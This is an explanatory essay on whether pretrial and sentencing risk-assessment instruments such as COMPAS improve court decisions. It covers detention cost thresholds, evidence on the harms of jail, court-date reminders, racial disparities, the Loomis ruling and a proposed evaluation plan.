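Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will cause some harm if released, *H* the cost of that harm and *D* the cost of detaining the person. Detention is worthwhile only if:

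*p* × *H* > *D*

Dividing both sides by *H* gives the lowest risk that could justify detention, *D*/*H*. This threshold depends on the harm the court fears, so no single percentage can suit every case. For example, Slobogin's standard of about 45% would justify detention only if the new crime would be more than 2.2 times as bad as the detention. A robbery may be that bad, but a shoplifting is unlikely to be.

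In the 1,000-person example, detaining the 200 people with the highest scores prevents at most 70 new arrests, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one arrest is worth more than about 2.9 detentions (200/70). As a court lowers its cut-off, each additional detention prevents fewer arrests. Detaining the next 200 people prevents at most 50, so preventing each of those arrests must be worth more than four detentions.

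These figures include the harm of detaining the 70 people who would have been arrested. For simplicity, the formula that Ben-Michael and colleagues use leaves out that kind of harm and counts only mistaken decisions. If only the 130 needless detentions count, each arrest has to be as bad as just 1.9 needless detentions.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson argue that American law supports the stricter calculation. Courts may detain people before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but they may not punish anyone before trial. They conclude that a court must therefore count the full harm to everyone it detains, including those who would have offended if released.

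To estimate the harm of being jailed, researchers asked people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been in jail or had been victims of crime.

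Few predictions could justify detention on these values. In a study of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, people in the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of being arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to detain 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. If that offence were an aggravated assault, the detentions would do about 40 times as much harm as they prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing instrument can identify people whose detention would be justified.

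Arrests undercount crime, but even if there were two violent offences for every arrest, a court would still have to detain 20 people to prevent one violent offence. The conclusion is weaker for the most serious crimes, since a murder does far more harm than an assault. The survey answers are also hypothetical, and a median doesn't show how much respondents disagreed.

Some people would object that a defendant's liberty should count for less than a victim's safety. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that this intuition is strong, particularly when the defendant has credibly threatened someone, but find it hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. To justify detaining the COMPAS group to prevent assaults, a court would also have to discount a defendant's liberty very heavily, valuing a month of it at less than a fortieth of what the median respondent did.

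### What detention does to people

The survey measures how people feel about jail. Other researchers have measured what happens to defendants afterwards, often by comparing similar people whose cases went to lenient or strict judges. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, review this research. The most detailed study covers more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami:

| Outcome | Effect of pretrial detention, in percentage points |
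|---|---|
| Failure to appear | −15.6 |
| New arrest before the case ends | −18.9 |
| New arrest after the case ends | +12.1 |
| Conviction | +14.0 |
| Formal employment three to four years later | −9.4 |

The rise in convictions comes mainly from guilty pleas, perhaps because a person in jail can often go home sooner by pleading guilty. A conviction then makes it harder to find work, and people without work may be more likely to offend.

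These later arrests change the calculation of whether detention is worthwhile. Detaining 100 people like those in the study would prevent about 19 new arrests before trial, so preventing one arrest would have to justify about five detentions. But detention would also lead to about 12 later arrests. The net reduction would then be about seven, so preventing one arrest would have to justify about 15 detentions. This leaves out the roughly 16 failures to appear that detention would also prevent.

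The study estimates that detaining one such defendant has a net cost to society of $55,143 to $99,124. The estimate includes jail costs, crime, the cost of finding people who miss court, and lost earnings and benefits. It excludes the loss of liberty itself and any effect of detention in deterring other people from crime.

All these estimates concern defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain. These defendants made up only about 13% of the sample and were more likely than other defendants to face minor or non-violent charges. Detaining someone whom every judge considers dangerous might have quite different effects.

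Short stays in jail may be particularly hard to justify. *Locked up and awaiting trial* (DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, 2025) compared people detained for at least a week with people detained for a day or less. Those held longer had roughly 50% higher odds of a missed court date or an arrest, and 36% higher odds of conviction. Someone released after a week may have lost a job, and still has most of the case ahead in which to miss a hearing. However, people were not detained at random, so some of the difference may come from factors the researchers could not adjust for.

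A perfect ranking by risk could also lead courts to detain the wrong people, because *D* differs between defendants. Two people may have the same risk, but one of them might lose a job and custody of a child if jailed. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, warns that the defendants at highest risk may also be those whom jail harms most. Yang proposes "net benefit" instruments that predict both the risk of releasing a person and the harm of detaining them. To build one, researchers would need to link court records to data on jobs, health and families, which few courts hold.

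### Help instead of prediction

If detention is so costly, a court may gain more by changing what defendants do than by predicting it better. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, sent automated text messages to about half of 5,709 clients seven days, three days and one day before each hearing.

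| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for missing the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Warrant for missing any court date | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed for missing court | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The reminders cost about 60 cents per defendant per case. Sending them to 1,000 defendants costs about $600 and keeps about 14 people out of jail, or roughly $43 per person kept out. With the margin of error, the number kept out of jail ranges from about 2 to 26.

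Earlier trials of reminders were less consistent. Of the five that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, two found clear reductions in missed court dates or warrants, and two found smaller reductions that chance could explain. The fifth found slightly more warrants among people who received reminders, though chance could explain that too.

Reminders can work only if people miss court by accident, and many seem to. *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, describes a survey of people jailed for missing court in Kentucky and Utah. Most gave several reasons, and the most common was that they forgot the date or never knew about it. Among those who gave only one reason, 28% said they had no transport, which a text message cannot fix. People facing more serious charges were more likely to say they missed court deliberately.

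Better prediction helps less if the judge's usual response has little effect. In Dane County, researchers estimated that cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. Dobbie and Yang describe a reform in Philadelphia that sharply reduced money bail. The number of people released did not change, and neither missed court dates nor new crimes rose significantly. Some release conditions may even backfire. In a study that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research summarises, people who had to take drug tests were half as likely to complete pretrial supervision as similar people who did not.

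The evidence that reminders reduce missed court dates is stronger than the evidence that giving judges a score does. A court can text reminders to everyone and use scores, if at all, to decide who gets more expensive help such as transport. Reminders do not help a judge decide whether a defendant will attack someone, so the case for better prediction is strongest for violence, where instruments produce many false positives.

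### Other things a court may value

An instrument could make judges more consistent without making them more accurate on average. Inquest describes a study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments in which judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 4% more likely to order detention. Most people would call it unfair for a defendant's liberty to depend on which judge is working that day. But an instrument makes judges more consistent only if they follow it to a similar extent, and in Kentucky some judges followed the recommendation much more closely than others.

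A court may also want to reduce racial disparities. Dobbie and Yang report that among felony defendants in the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 40% of Black defendants, 36% of Hispanic defendants and 28% of white defendants stayed in jail because they had not paid bail. No instrument can equalise every measure of error when base rates differ, so the court has to specify which gap to narrow.

Comparing only defendants with the same charge can hide some racial disparity. Dobbie and Yang give the example of a judge who releases defendants charged over powder cocaine at a higher rate than those charged over crack, but treats defendants within each group alike. If police arrest more Black people for crack and more white people for powder, an analysis that adjusts for the charge will find no racial disparity.

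Defendants also need to be able to challenge the reasons for a decision. A defence lawyer can recalculate a PSA score from the published weights and point out a wrongly recorded conviction. With COMPAS, the lawyer can check the recorded answers but not how the company combines them. When a judge decides without an instrument, the lawyer can challenge only the reasoning that the judge explains.

At sentencing, a court also has to keep punishment in proportion to the offence. A judge who gave a petty thief ten years because of an accurate prediction of further thefts would prevent some crime, but the sentence would be unjust.

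### What courts require of an instrument

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered both secrecy and proportion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited this as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took account of his sex.

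The court ruled against him but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court called risk assessment "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because sentences have purposes other than preventing reoffending.

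These limits are hard to apply together. The court also said that judges may consider a score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, which is a decision about whether to imprison them. If other reasons must support every sentence independently, a score can do little more than confirm what the judge already thinks. This limits both the harm from a bad score and the benefit of a good one.

The ruling requires reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including that nobody had yet completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population and that users must constantly monitor risk assessment tools and adjust them as populations change. But the court let judges keep using COMPAS without waiting for the local study. It had read conflicting research from other states and said it was in no position to judge the science.

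Other standards also lack a comparison with judges. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin cites an Ohio law that requires the state's corrections department to choose a "validated" tool, and guidance from the National Center for State Courts that risk scores should not make a sentence harsher or more lenient. An instrument could pass even the local testing that researchers recommend and still predict worse than the judges who use it.

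### The evidence a court would need

A court that wanted to know whether an instrument would improve its decisions could collect most of the evidence from its own cases.

| When | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | What happens now? | Release rates, days in jail and each type of misconduct, by judge and by racial group |
| Before adoption | Do the scores predict local outcomes? | Scores for past cases, with the failure rate at each score for each group |
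| Before adoption | Do the scores rank people better than judges do? | Misconduct at equal release rates, using differences between lenient and strict judges, or judges' own recorded estimates of risk |
| Before adoption | Is the cut-off in the right place? | The number of people the framework would detain, and a public statement of how many detentions one prevented crime is worth |
| After adoption | Do judges decide better with the score? | A trial that gives judges the score in a random half of cases |
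| After adoption | Do overrides help? | The judge's reason for each override, and what the defendant did if released |
| After adoption | Do the results last? | New failure rates every year and after any change in court rules, and several years of data on judges' decisions |

A randomised trial is the most useful item in the table and the hardest for one court to carry out. In the first-year data from Dane County, 1,891 cases gave a margin of error of about 73 errors per 1,000. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so narrowing it to 20 per 1,000 would take about 25,000 cases. A county with 2,000 suitable cases a year would need more than 12 years to collect them. Smaller courts would have to run a trial together, using the same instrument, framework and definition of misconduct.
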